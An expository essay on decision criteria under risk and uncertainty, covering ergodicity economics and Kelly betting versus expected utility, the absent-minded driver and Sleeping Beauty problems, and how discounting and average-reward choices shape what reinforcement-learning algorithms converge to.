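*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) uses a fair coin toss as its example. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. Expected wealth grows by 5% a round, because the average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. After two rounds, a player who started with $1 has $2.25, $0.90, $0.90 or $0.36, with equal probability. The mean is about $1.10, but three of the four outcomes are losses.

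In a long game, about half of the tosses come up heads. One head and one tail multiply wealth by 0.9, so the typical growth factor per round is √0.9, or about 0.949, a loss of about 5%. After 100 rounds, mean wealth is 1.05<sup>100</sup>, or about 131, times the starting amount, while median wealth is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.005, times that amount. Only about 14% of players are ahead, and about 1% have at least the mean. A few very large fortunes account for most of the mean.

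The result changes if the stakes stay fixed. Suppose heads adds 50 cents and tails subtracts 40 cents, however much money the player has. She still gains 5 cents a round on average, but now about 86% of players are ahead after 100 rounds.

Peters and Gell-Mann explain the difference with ergodicity, a concept from statistical physics. They call a quantity ergodic if its expected value stays constant and its average over time converges to that value with probability 1. The change in dollars per round is ergodic with fixed stakes but not with proportional stakes, because then the size of each gain or loss depends on how much money the player has.

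### From dynamics to a utility function

Let W<sub>T</sub> be wealth after T rounds. Under additive dynamics, each round adds an independent random amount Δ from the same distribution, and the law of large numbers gives

$$\frac{W_T-W_0}{T}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t\ \longrightarrow\ E[\Delta].$$

Someone who wants the highest long-run gain per round should therefore maximise expected dollars, which amounts to having a linear utility function. Under multiplicative dynamics, each round multiplies wealth by an independent random factor r. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

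$$\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{W_T}{W_0}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln r_t\ \longrightarrow\ E[\ln r].$$

Maximising the expected logarithm of wealth now gives the highest long-run growth rate. For the coin toss, E[ln r] is half of ln 0.9, or about −0.053, so a player who follows this rule refuses to play.

In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed logarithmic utility as a description of how much people value money. As Peters notes in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011), the growth calculation is mathematically equivalent to Bernoulli's. Peters and Gell-Mann instead attribute the logarithm to the person's circumstances, and write that "we do not get to choose the mode of repetition".

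In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2026) extend the argument to other dynamics. They look for a function of wealth that grows at a steady average rate with random fluctuations of constant size. If such a function exists, maximising its expected value also maximises long-run growth. They show that almost any smooth, increasing utility function is the right one for *some* dynamics. For instance, the square root fits wealth whose fluctuations are proportional in size to the square root of wealth.

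The reverse does not hold, since some dynamics have no matching utility function. Suppose wealth x follows

$$dx=a(x)\,dt+b(x)\,dB,$$

where a(x) is the average change per unit of time, b(x) is the size of the fluctuations and B is a continuous random walk. Peters and Adamou prove that a matching function exists only if, for some constants α and β,

$$a(x)=b(x)\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}+\frac{b'(x)}{2}\right).$$

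For a person whose savings are all in shares, a and b are both proportional to x, so the condition holds and the matching function is the logarithm. If she also saves a fixed amount from her salary, a(x) becomes s + μx while b(x) is still σx. Only the right-hand side is then proportional to x, so no function fits exactly. The logarithm becomes a better approximation as her savings grow relative to her salary. Many people have both a salary and investments, so even if the theory's premises are accepted, it often gives them only an approximate utility function.

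### Kelly's bets and Samuelson's objection

The growth rule is older than ergodicity economics. In 1956 John Kelly worked out how much to bet on a biased coin when a win doubles the stake and a loss forfeits it. According to *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game*, the gambler should bet a fraction 2p − 1 of their wealth on each toss, where p is the probability of winning, so a 60% chance of winning calls for a 20% bet. Kelly showed that maximising expected log wealth gives the highest long-run growth rate, as Ziemba (2016) explains in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*. According to Ziemba, the strategy also maximises median wealth and minimises the time needed to reach a large goal, but it can require extremely large bets when the odds are very favourable.

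Kelly's method gives a better answer to the 1.5/0.6 gamble than playing with everything or refusing to play. If the player stakes a fraction f of her wealth each round, her long-run growth rate is

$$\tfrac12\ln(1+0.5f)+\tfrac12\ln(1-0.4f),$$

which is highest at f = 1/4. Here is how three stakes compare over 100 rounds, for a player who starts with $1:

| Share staked each round | Typical growth per round | Median wealth | Mean wealth | Expected square root of wealth |
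|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | +0.6% | 1.86 | 3.46 | 1.59 |
| Half | 0% | 1.00 | 11.8 | 1.86 |
| Everything | −5.1% | 0.005 | 131 | 0.97 |

Facing the same coin and the same multiplicative dynamics, a player with logarithmic utility stakes a quarter of their wealth, one with square-root utility stakes half, and one who maximises expected dollars stakes everything.

Followers of Kelly can reply that the player who stakes a quarter will eventually be ahead of the square-root player. If both bet on the same tosses, she has about a 69% chance of being ahead after 100 rounds and about a 96% chance after 1,000. The probability approaches 1 as the game continues. Ross (1999) reports that this property led some writers to call any significantly different strategy irrational.

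The economist Paul Samuelson accepted the mathematics but argued in *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971) that virtual certainty of ending up richer does not make the growth strategy optimal for any finite number of rounds. For example, after 1,000 rounds, the square-root player's expected square root of wealth is about 498 if she stakes half each time and about 106 if she stakes a quarter. The chance that staking half leaves her with more than staking a quarter has shrunk to 4%, but the fortunes she could win in those cases have grown faster than their probability has fallen, so by her utility function, following Kelly becomes a worse choice as the game gets longer.

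Samuelson had used the same reasoning, that a small probability can matter if enough is at stake, against a gambler who takes too much comfort from good odds. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), he pointed out that a long series of favourable bets makes a gain virtually certain but not completely certain, and that the improbable loss would be very large. He later wrote, in Institutional Investor's *The Backward Art of Investing Money*, that only people with logarithmic utility should maximise the geometric mean.

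### The economists' critique and the reply

The dispute resumed after Peters, in *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019), accused economists of assuming ergodicity without noticing it. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, answered that expected utility theory makes no assumption about time. The theory ranks probability distributions over outcomes, and it applies to a choice that one person makes once. A person can use expected utility to choose without ever receiving it, and can consider what might happen without believing in parallel universes.

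They also give an example in which maximising growth seems plainly wrong. A person with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes. Process A divides her wealth by 1,000 every round. Process B multiplies it by 10 with probability 0.9999, and otherwise by 10<sup>−200,000</sup>. A lowers the base-10 logarithm of her wealth by 3 per round, and B lowers it by about 19 on average, so A has the higher growth rate. But after three rounds A leaves her with a thousandth of a cent, whereas B gives her a 99.97% chance of having $10 million.

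A defender can rightly object that three rounds are too few for a long-run criterion. After enough rounds, B will almost certainly have ruined her more thoroughly than A. But she has an even chance of avoiding B's disaster for about 6,900 rounds, and until it happens she is far better off than under A. If the growth rule applies only in the long run, we need another rule for deciding when the long run has begun. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance*, a study of the logarithmic strategy, finds that the wait can be quite long for risky investments such as business ventures, though a moderate number of plays is enough when risk is low.

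Doctor and colleagues add that people care about more than their final wealth. For example, people want to avoid a temporary collapse in income and to spend more while raising children, and a single growth rate does not reflect these preferences.

Peters and Adamou reply that expected utility has no obvious relevance to a person who will never experience the average over possible worlds. They write that "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility". In the long run, someone whose utility function does not match her dynamics will almost surely have less wealth, and therefore less utility, than someone whose function does. The square-root player, for example, almost surely ends up with a smaller square root of wealth than the player who follows Kelly. Samuelson had already granted this, but he argued that she can still have good reason to give weight to the improbable cases in which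 she ends up with more. Peters and Adamou use "maximise utility" to mean "almost surely end up with more utility", whereas the economists use it to mean "have the highest expected utility".

Two other critics, Matthew Ford and John Kay, argue that ergodicity economics avoids the problem of uncertainty by working only where uncertainty has disappeared. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023) reply that this description of their theory is wrong, but acknowledge that the criticism would be justified if the description were accurate.

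### What people did in the laboratory

Ergodicity economics also makes a prediction about behaviour. If people maximise growth, they should become more averse to risk when the dynamics change from additive to multiplicative. Experimenters measure this with the family of utility functions

$$u(x)=\frac{x^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta},$$

where η is the degree of risk aversion. The function is linear at η = 0, equivalent to the square root at η = 1/2, and becomes the logarithm as η approaches 1. Growth optimality predicts η = 0 under additive dynamics and η = 1 under multiplicative dynamics, while a fixed utility function from this family predicts the same η under both.

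Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested 18 people in Copenhagen on two days. Participants began each day with an endowment of 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155, and learned by observation how each of several abstract images changed their wealth. On the additive day an image added or subtracted up to 428 kroner, and on the multiplicative day it multiplied wealth by a factor between roughly one half and two. Participants then made 312 choices between two gambles, where each gamble gave an equal chance of two images. They did not see the results, and ten of their chosen gambles, drawn at random, determined their final payment.

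The most likely value of η was about 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day. The average increase per person was 1.001, with a 95% credible interval from 0.83 to 1.17. In the 25 choices per day on which linear and logarithmic utility disagreed, participants chose the option favored by logarithmic utility 49% of the time under additive dynamics and 72% of the time under multiplicative dynamics.

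Doctor and colleagues, commenting on an earlier version of the study, argued that its analysis treated every choice as if participants received its outcome immediately. Participants received only a final payment, which depended on many choices and which the experimenters kept within limits. People also find it harder to predict the result of repeated multiplication than of repeated addition, so participants may have been more cautious on the multiplicative day because they were less sure of the odds, even if their utility function had not changed.

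A preregistered replication, *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026), removes some of these doubts. It tested 58 people, who saw their wealth change on the screen after each of 160 choices per condition and were paid in proportion to their final wealth in the game. The group estimate of η was 0.10 under additive dynamics and 1.06 under multiplicative dynamics, and all 58 individual estimates were higher under multiplicative dynamics. However, the individual estimates are partly based on the group's data, which makes people look more alike than separate estimates would.

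The shift now looks robust in this kind of game, and hidden wealth cannot fully explain it. But the analysis still treats each choice separately, participants could not lose their own money, and the two studies share a laboratory and an author. Evidence from another group is weaker. In *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022) found that time pressure made people more likely to choose the growth-maximising option in a multiplicative setting but had no effect in an additive one.

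If every further experiment confirmed the shift, we would know that people adapt to the dynamics, but not that a person who fails to adapt is making a mistake. Skjold and colleagues also found that people who were more risk-averse in one condition tended to be more risk-averse in the other, with a correlation of 0.44. If one participant has an η of 1.4 and another 0.8, the data do not show that either has misjudged what wealth is worth to them. Nor would a consistent shift show that adapting is correct, because people can be consistently wrong. Doctor and colleagues, for example, cite evidence that people underestimate exponential growth.

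### Where the value judgement enters

The derivation of the logarithmic rule combines a theorem with a proposal. The theorem is that, under multiplicative dynamics, the growth rate of wealth converges to E[ln r] with probability 1. The proposal is that a person ought to maximize this growth rate. Peters and Gell-Mann openly present this proposal as a new definition of rationality. The dynamics select the logarithm only for someone who already accepts that definition.

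Peters and Adamou present the aim as nothing more than a preference for more wealth over less. Their criterion is to choose a process x over an alternative x* if, for any ε > 0, there is a waiting time after which

$$P(\text{gain under }x>\text{gain under }x^{*})>1-\varepsilon .$$

This criterion requires much more than a preference for more wealth over less. It ignores how long the favoured option takes to pull ahead, how much the person would gain or lose by choosing differently, and what happens in the meantime. Suppose someone who has $1 can either let it grow at 1% a year or save $1 million every year without interest. The criterion favours letting the dollar grow, because after about 2,150 years that option pulls ahead and stays ahead.

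Because we live only once, we can't justify maximising expected dollars by arguing that the gains and losses will average out if we play often enough. Peters and Gell-Mann quote a decision theory textbook that makes this mistake. In the 1.5/0.6 gamble, a player who repeatedly stakes everything will almost surely lose nearly all of it. But a person can avoid that mistake without adopting the growth rule's logarithm. Even the square-root player refuses to stake everything, because it would lower her expected square root from 1 to 0.97 over 100 rounds.

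The appeal to a single life also counts against the growth rule. A person with one life plays a finite number of rounds, so she experiences neither the infinite-time average nor the average over possible worlds. After 100 rounds, she has a single outcome from a wide distribution. The claim that the logarithmic strategy wins "with probability 1" in the limit is also about all the histories she might have had. It gives no weight to a set of histories whose combined probability shrinks to zero, and the dispute with Samuelson was over whether to ignore them.

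One rule for finite lives, which could replace the infinite limit, is to choose whichever option is more likely to leave you richer. This rule can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose that three independent lotteries each pay one of three prizes with equal probability: A pays $2, $4 or $9, B pays $1, $6 or $8, and C pays $3, $5 or $7. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9.

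A further problem is that everyone who gambles repeatedly has a last gamble. Peters and Gell-Mann say that their methods are not meant for a bet after which the player drops dead, and they consider such cases atypical. Latané (1959), an early advocate of the growth strategy, likewise excluded unique choices, such as risking one's fortune and life on a single venture. But to evaluate her last gamble, a gambler needs to know how much she values different amounts of final wealth, perhaps as a bequest. That valuation also determines her earlier choices, which she can find by working backwards. If she values final wealth at its square root, she should stake half of her wealth in every round, however many rounds there are.

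The growth rate is the average change in log wealth, so it has the same weakness as average reward. A player who gives away 99% of her money before the first round has the same long-run growth rate as one who keeps it.

The dynamics still affect what a person should do, whatever her values. If three players of the 1.5/0.6 gamble each toss their own coin and share their combined wealth equally after every round, their wealth typically grows by about 1.6% a round, while a lone player's typically shrinks by about 5%. Anyone who cares about money would want to know this. But how much a player should stake, alone or in a group, depends on how she weighs a likely modest gain against an unlikely fortune.

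## Decision problems in which the agent forgets

Samuelson and the followers of Kelly disagreed about how to value different amounts of final wealth. Suppose instead that everyone agrees on the payoff at every possible end of a process, on all the probabilities, and on maximising the expected payoff. In a finite MDP that is certain to end, this determines which policies are optimal, but it may not if the decision maker forgets.

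The decision maker in an MDP always observes the current state. In problems where she cannot, game theorists group the decision points she cannot tell apart into *information sets*. Her strategy must use the same action, or the same probabilities, throughout an information set. A problem has perfect recall if all points in an information set share the same record of earlier information sets and actions. Otherwise it has *imperfect recall*. In an example from *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), a footballer picks a side before the whistle, forgets that choice, and picks again when kicking. *Absent-mindedness* is the special case in which a path passes through the same information set more than once, so the decision maker cannot tell whether she has been there before.

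### The absent-minded driver

The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first motorway exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and driving past both leads to a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same, and at the second he won't remember passing the first.

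If he could tell the exits apart, he would get 4. As it is, always exiting brings 0 and always continuing brings 1. He does better by randomising. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

$$V(p)=4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2 .$$

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Randomising can beat every deterministic strategy only when the agent is absent-minded.

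Now the driver reaches an exit, as he knew he would. Under his plan, he reaches the second exit on two trips out of three, so three out of every five exits he sees are first exits. He therefore believes with probability 3/5 that he is at the first. Suppose he considers continuing with a new probability q, both here and at the next exit if there is one. This is worth V(q) if he is at the first exit and 4(1 − q) + q if he is at the second. His expected payoff is

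$$\tfrac35\,(4q-3q^2)+\tfrac25\,(4-3q),$$

which is highest at q = 1/3. Changing to 1/3 appears to raise his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8, although he has learned nothing new and wants the same things as before. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 on every trip averages only 1.

The driver would revise the new plan too. If he continues with probability 1/3, he should assign probability 3/4 to being at the first exit, and by the same calculation he should then continue with probability 1/2. Further revisions converge to 4/9, the only probability he would not revise. That plan earns about 1.19 per trip.

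These revisions are wrong because they count the second exit twice. V(q) already includes what the driver will do at the second exit after passing the first, and the second term adds it again.

### Holding the other exit fixed

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that planning and acting involve different considerations but do not conflict. In their view, a driver at one exit controls only what he does there. He should expect to follow the plan at the other exit, whatever he does now. With a plan of 2/3, his options are:

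| | At the first exit (probability 3/5) | At the second exit (probability 2/5) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit now | 0 | 4 | 8/5 |
| Continue now | 2 | 1 | 8/5 |

Continuing at the first exit is worth 2 because he will then go home with probability 1/3 and to the motel with probability 2/3. Since the two actions are equally good, he has no reason to abandon the plan. Exiting would be better if he had planned to continue with a probability above 2/3, and continuing would be better if he had planned on a lower one. Continuing with probability 2/3 is therefore the only *ratifiable* plan, meaning the only one whose actions still look best to someone who assumes that he follows it.

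The argument works only if the driver can randomise. If he plans always to continue, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either exit, so exiting now is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1. If he plans always to exit, he knows he is at the first exit, and continuing now and exiting at the second would get him home. Neither plan is ratifiable, although always continuing is the better plan when judged in advance.

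In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), a reply to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein ask why the driver should assume that he changes his mind only at the current exit. If he decides to exit more often here, he may well reason the same way at the next exit, which looks identical. They accept that holding his behavior at the other exit fixed is plausible, but not that it is the only way to understand the problem.

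In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Gilboa argues that a properly formulated problem never puts two points on the same path into one information set. He replaces the driver with two agents who are equally likely to act first. In their only equilibrium where both behave alike, each again continues with probability 2/3. But as Piccione and Rubinstein point out, the agents have another equilibrium, in which one always exits and the other always continues. Its expected payoff is 2, because the agent who continues acts first half the time. A single driver who cannot tell the exits apart cannot achieve this, so the new description changes the problem.

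### Sleeping Beauty and the unit of averaging

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga discussed in 2000, experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. Each time she wakes, she states her credence x, which is how probable she thinks it is that the coin landed heads. "Thirders" say that x should be 1/3, and "halvers" say 1/2.

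Suppose that we score each answer by its squared error, which is (1 − x)² after heads and x² after tails. The expected *total* error in one experiment is

$$\tfrac12(1-x)^2+\tfrac12\left(x^2+x^2\right).$$

Its derivative is 3x − 1, so the best answer is 1/3. If we instead take the *mean* error within each experiment, the two errors after tails count as one:

$$\tfrac12(1-x)^2+\tfrac12\cdot\frac{x^2+x^2}{2}.$$

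The derivative is now 2x − 1, so the best answer is 1/2. Over many repetitions, scoring by the total favours the answer with the lowest average error per waking, because Beauty's answer does not affect how often she wakes. Scoring by the mean favours the answer with the lowest average error per experiment.

Both calculations use the same coin, schedule of wakings and score for a single answer. Planning ahead does not help Beauty choose between them, because before falling asleep she could aim for either a low total score or a low mean score.

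Real payments can settle the unit. If Beauty receives a separate bet at each waking, she keeps every gain and bears every loss, so her total matters. But her credence alone still does not determine which bets she should accept. The table shows what two bets seem to be worth when she wakes. Both lose $1 after tails, but after heads Bet A wins $1.10 and Bet B wins $3. Piccione and Rubinstein use the stakes of Bet A in a problem with the same structure.

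| Beauty's reasoning | Bet A | Bet B |
|---|---|---|
| Credence 1/3, choice affects this waking only | −$0.30 | +$0.33 |
| Credence 1/3, same choice at both wakings | −$0.97 | −$0.33 |
| Credence 1/2, choice affects this waking only | +$0.05 | +$1.00 |
| Credence 1/2, same choice at both wakings | −$0.45 | +$0.50 |
| True average per experiment if she always accepts | −$0.45 | +$0.50 |

A halver who considers each waking separately accepts Bet A and loses money on average. A thirder who treats her choice as applying to both wakings turns down Bet B, which would make money on average. The agents in the other two rows refuse A and accept B. Both accept any bet of this form exactly when the gain is more than twice the loss.

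Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* discusses attempts to settle Beauty's credence by checking which choices each answer leads to. Such bets cannot settle it, because a thirder and a halver can make the same choices if they also disagree about what a choice affects.

### Optimal in advance and stable at the moment of choice

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) generalizes the two successful ways of reasoning into two definitions of equilibrium. One combines thirding with *causal decision theory*, under which an agent considers only what her present action causes. The other combines halving with *evidential decision theory*, under which she also treats her choice as evidence of what she does whenever she is in the same information set.

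The driver reasons causally if he holds his choice at the other exit fixed. If he reasons evidentially, he takes choosing q as evidence that he uses q at both exits, including one he may already have passed. Every trip reaches at least one exit, so a halver who reasons this way gives the three endings the same probabilities as he did in the bar. His expected payoff is therefore V(q), and he still chooses q = 2/3.

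Mixing the two approaches can make the driver abandon the best plan. A halver who plans to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit assigns probability 2/3 to being at the first exit. If he also treats his choice at the other exit as fixed, his expected payoff is 4/3 from exiting and 5/3 from continuing, so he prefers to continue with certainty.

Tewolde and colleagues show that a strategy that is optimal in advance is always an evidential equilibrium, and that every evidential equilibrium is a causal equilibrium. The first result holds because when an agent reasoning evidentially considers changing its action at one information set, it is considering another strategy it could have planned in advance, and no such strategy is better than the optimal one.

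The second part follows from calculus. The driver's gain from continuing once instead of exiting is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), where 1 + p is the expected number of exits he reaches. The numerator is the slope of V. At an optimum between 0 and 1 the slope is zero, so a single change brings no gain.

These results assume that the agent can randomise and uses the same strategy at every point in an information set. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) extends the causal result to many environments that respond to the agent's policy in other ways. It also shows that the result can fail when the response is discontinuous.

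An equilibrium need not be optimal in advance. Suppose a person chooses left or right twice and forgets the first choice before making the second. Choosing right twice pays 2, choosing left twice pays 1, and choosing one of each pays nothing. If she expects to choose left the other time, she should choose left now, so choosing left twice is an equilibrium of both kinds. *Imperfect-Recall Games* points out that raising the payoff of 2 can make this equilibrium arbitrarily worse than the best plan.

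A policy can also be a causal equilibrium when improving it requires changing more than one choice. Suppose a motorway has three exits, and leaving at the third is worth 6 while every other outcome is worth 0. A driver who always exits gains nothing by continuing once, because he will then leave at the second exit. Always exiting is therefore a causal equilibrium. It is not an evidential one, since continuing with probability 2/3 at every exit has an expected value of 8/9.

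Researchers often settle for causal equilibria because finding the best advance strategy is NP-hard. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues report that a leading commercial optimiser failed on all but tiny problems, whereas methods that look for causal equilibria worked on much larger ones. Causal equilibria are therefore useful to someone who needs an answer, but choosing left both times is still worse than choosing right both times.

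### Whether the description fixes the answer

There is a strong case that the driver's problem has one correct answer, which is to continue with probability 2/3. This earns 1.33 per trip on average, compared with 1.19 for 4/9 and 1 for 1/3. Since the driver's preferences never change and he expected to reach an exit, reaching one gives him no reason to accept less. Piccione and Rubinstein call commitment to the advance plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", though they do not think this resolves the paradox.

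*Imperfect-Recall Games* defends the same standpoint for AI systems and for teams whose members cannot communicate. It argues that such agents should judge an action by its effect on the expected payoff as assessed from the start, even if they can control only one decision at a time.

The reply is that "earns most" here means the highest average per trip, as judged from the bar. Suppose the driver instead notes at every exit what that trip eventually pays. Trips that pass the first exit produce two entries, so the average entry is

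$$\frac{2V(p)}{1+p}.$$

This is highest when p is about 0.53, where it is 1.67, compared with 1.60 at 2/3. But he receives each payoff only once, however many exits he sees, which is a good reason to count trips if he cares about what he receives per trip. Beauty's accuracy scores give no similar reason to choose one way of counting, because nothing in the experiment determines whether being wrong twice is worse than being wrong once.

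Piccione and Rubinstein also challenge the advance plan. Suppose the driver has a program that continues with probability 2/3 at each exit. At an exit, he can follow it or replace it, for the rest of the trip, with a program that uses a different probability. If he assumes that he followed the original program at any earlier exit, switching to 1/3 is worth 1.8 and following the original is worth 1.6. They suggest that a user should not want to replace a rational program.

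But the option to replace the program changes the problem, because it gives the driver a kind of memory. He can now behave differently at the two exits without knowing which is which. If he replaces the program with probability n whenever he has the choice, his expected payoff in the bar is

$$n+(1-n)\,\tfrac23\,\bigl(3n+2(1-n)\bigr)=\tfrac43+\tfrac n3-\tfrac{2n^2}{3}.$$

The best n is 1/4, which gives him 1.375 per trip, more than any plan in the original problem. When he follows this plan, accepting and replacing are equally good at an exit, so he again has no reason to depart from the plan when he acts.

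Whether a decision at one exit binds the driver at the next can therefore be part of the problem, and a fuller description would include it. The standpoint from which he should judge his choices is harder to settle by adding to the description. *Imperfect-Recall Games* allows that judging from the present moment onwards may suit people who care about how their choices affect their current selves. A driver with that concern can accept every payoff and probability in the description and still ask why the plan he made in the bar should bind him now.

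## What learning algorithms converge to

The absent-minded driver has to decide from which standpoint to judge his plan. A program that learns by trial and error seems to avoid such questions. It acts, receives rewards and adjusts its estimates, and in many environments it settles on a fixed policy. If the environment alone determined that policy, we could infer the correct criterion from the learner's behaviour instead of having to choose one.

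Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, converges to an optimal policy in any finite MDP if it keeps trying every action in every state and shrinks its adjustments at a suitable rate. But "optimal" here means optimal for the discount factor that the programmer chose.

### Two update rules

Q-learning stores a number Q(s, a) for each state and action. It estimates the discounted reward from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards. After a step with reward r and next state s′, the program changes one entry:

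$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Bigl[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Bigr].$$

The term in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a new one based on the latest step, and α is the fraction of the gap that the program closes. If all entries start at 0 and α is 0.1, taking Early for the first time raises its entry to 0.2.

An average-reward learner has no γ. Naik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward*, describes one called Differential Q-learning, developed with Yi Wan and Richard Sutton. It also keeps an estimate R̄ of the long-run reward per step, and uses the same error δ to update both:

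$$\delta=r-\bar R+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a),$$

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\delta,\qquad \bar R\leftarrow\bar R+\eta\alpha\delta.$$

The entries are now relative values, which measure how far an action's rewards run ahead of the long-run average.

| Part of the update | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Next state s′ | The environment |
| Reward r | The environment, once someone has written the reward function |
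| Action a | The designer's exploration rule, applied to the current estimates |
| γ | The designer, unless it stands for a real chance of ending |
| Subtracting R̄ | The designer decides to subtract an average, and the environment determines its size |
| The maximum over a′ | The designer's assumption that the best actions will follow |
| α, η and the starting values | The designer |

The step sizes α and η mainly affect how fast the program learns. In a task where customers queue for ten servers, Naik found that Differential Q-learning performed about equally well for values of η from 0.125 to 2. The discount factor, the subtraction of R̄ and the maximum matter more because they define the quantity the program estimates.

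The program must also explore. If every entry starts at 0 and the program always picks the action with the highest entry, it may take Early first, raise that entry above 0, and never try Late.

### The orchards as a learning task

Suppose that each program can practise on the orchard problem as often as it needs, with a payment of 1.2 for Late. The estimates at the start settle as follows:

| Learner | Early | Late | Learned choice |
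|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, γ = 0.5 | 2.67 | 2.53 | Early |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.9 | 10.53 | 10.67 | Late |
| Differential Q-learning | 0.5 | 0.7 | Late |

The two Q-learning programs can have exactly the same experience, year by year, and still learn opposite choices.

In the last row, R̄ settles at 1. A crop year yields 1 more than the average and a rest year 1 less, so facing a crop year is worth 1 more than facing a rest year. Early yields a reward of 2 and leads to a rest year, while Late yields 1.2 and leads to a crop year, so Late is ahead by 1.2 + 1 − 2 = 0.2. Only this difference matters, because the update determines relative values only up to a constant, and entries of 5.5 and 5.7 would be equally valid.

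Both orchards have the same average reward, so the learner makes a finer distinction than the average-reward criterion it is named after. Here its ranking matches the bias, but it does not always. In the earlier process, one action in state 1 gives a reward of 2 and always leads to state 2, while the other gives 1.5 and is equally likely to lead to state 2 or stay in state 1. State 1's value is 1 higher than state 2's, so the second action's chance of staying in state 1 exactly offsets its lower reward. The learner therefore assigns the two actions equal values although the first has the higher bias, so the update rule's ranking matches neither average reward nor bias.

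### Restarts

A program could not learn the values in the table from a single run, because it would choose an orchard once, update one entry once and never return to the start. Somebody has to restart the process many times, and how they restart it affects what the program learns.

One method moves the program back to the start now and then without treating the jump as a transition. The last update before the jump uses the state that would have come next, so the program still estimates the value of an endless process. The values in the table apply to restarts of this kind.

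Another method is to make the jump part of the process, as if one lease ended and another began. If this happens with probability 1/2 after each year, Early earns an average of 1.33 per year and Late 1.27, so Differential Q-learning takes Early. If the probability is 1/10, the averages are 1.05 and 1.07, and it takes Late. The program has no discount factor, but it makes the same choices as one that discounts at 0.5 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, because a constant chance of ending is equivalent to discounting. Unless the restarts represent something real, such as leases ending, the designer has chosen a discount factor by choosing how often to restart.

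### An average in which the discount factor drops out

One mathematical result appears to make the choice of γ harmless. Suppose that under a given policy a process spends a fraction d(s) of its time in state s in the long run, and earns r̄ per step. Let J be the average of the policy's discounted values, weighted by these fractions:

$$J=\sum_s d(s)\,v_\gamma(s).$$

The discounted value of a state is its expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. If we draw the current state according to d, the next state also has the distribution d, because these are the long-run fractions. Averaging both sides therefore gives

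$$J=\bar r+\gamma J,\qquad\text{so}\qquad J=\frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}.$$

We can also see this by following a single reward. It has weight 1 in the discounted value at its own step, γ at the step before, γ² at the step before that, and so on. These weights sum to 1/(1 − γ) for every reward.

For the orchards with γ = 0.9, the value is 10.53 at the start of a crop year and 9.47 at the start of a rest year. The average is 10, which is 1/(1 − 0.9). Ranking policies by J gives the same order as ranking them by average reward, whatever the discount factor.

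Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, use this identity to argue against discounting in continuing tasks, which have no natural end. They consider problems with too many states to list, where the program must use *function approximation*, such as a neural network. This represents the states with fewer numbers than there are states, and cannot express every possible policy.

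Suppose, for example, that a program manages an orchard but cannot tell crop years from rest years, so it has to give the trees the same treatment every year. Feeding them yields 2 in a crop year and nothing in a rest year. Pruning yields 1 in a crop year and 1.1 in a rest year. With γ = 0.5, the values are:

| Policy | Value from a crop year | Value from a rest year | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
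| Always feed | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Always prune | 2.07 | 2.13 | 1.05 |

A program that could recognise the years would feed in crop years and prune in rest years, which is best from both states. For a program that can't, feeding is better from one state and pruning from the other. A discounted optimal policy is usually defined as one that is best from every state, so no policy available to this second program is optimal.

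Naik and colleagues conclude that the designer needs a single number for each policy, and they consider several ways to weight the states. They write that weighting only the starting state would give "undue importance to the early part of an agent's lifetime". Weighting states by how often the policy visits them in the long run gives J, which amounts to average reward. Letting γ approach 1 also leads to average reward, whatever the weights. The designer would have to supply any other fixed weights as extra information. They therefore recommend maximising average reward directly.

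Their argument shows that a discounted objective is incomplete when no policy is best from every starting state. Weighting the starting states completes it, so discounting can still define an optimisation problem. If the orchard program always starts in a crop year and γ = 0.5, feeding is the better policy. Whether the early part of a lifetime deserves that much weight depends on what matters, which could differ between a data centre's cooling system and a grower who will retire in ten years.

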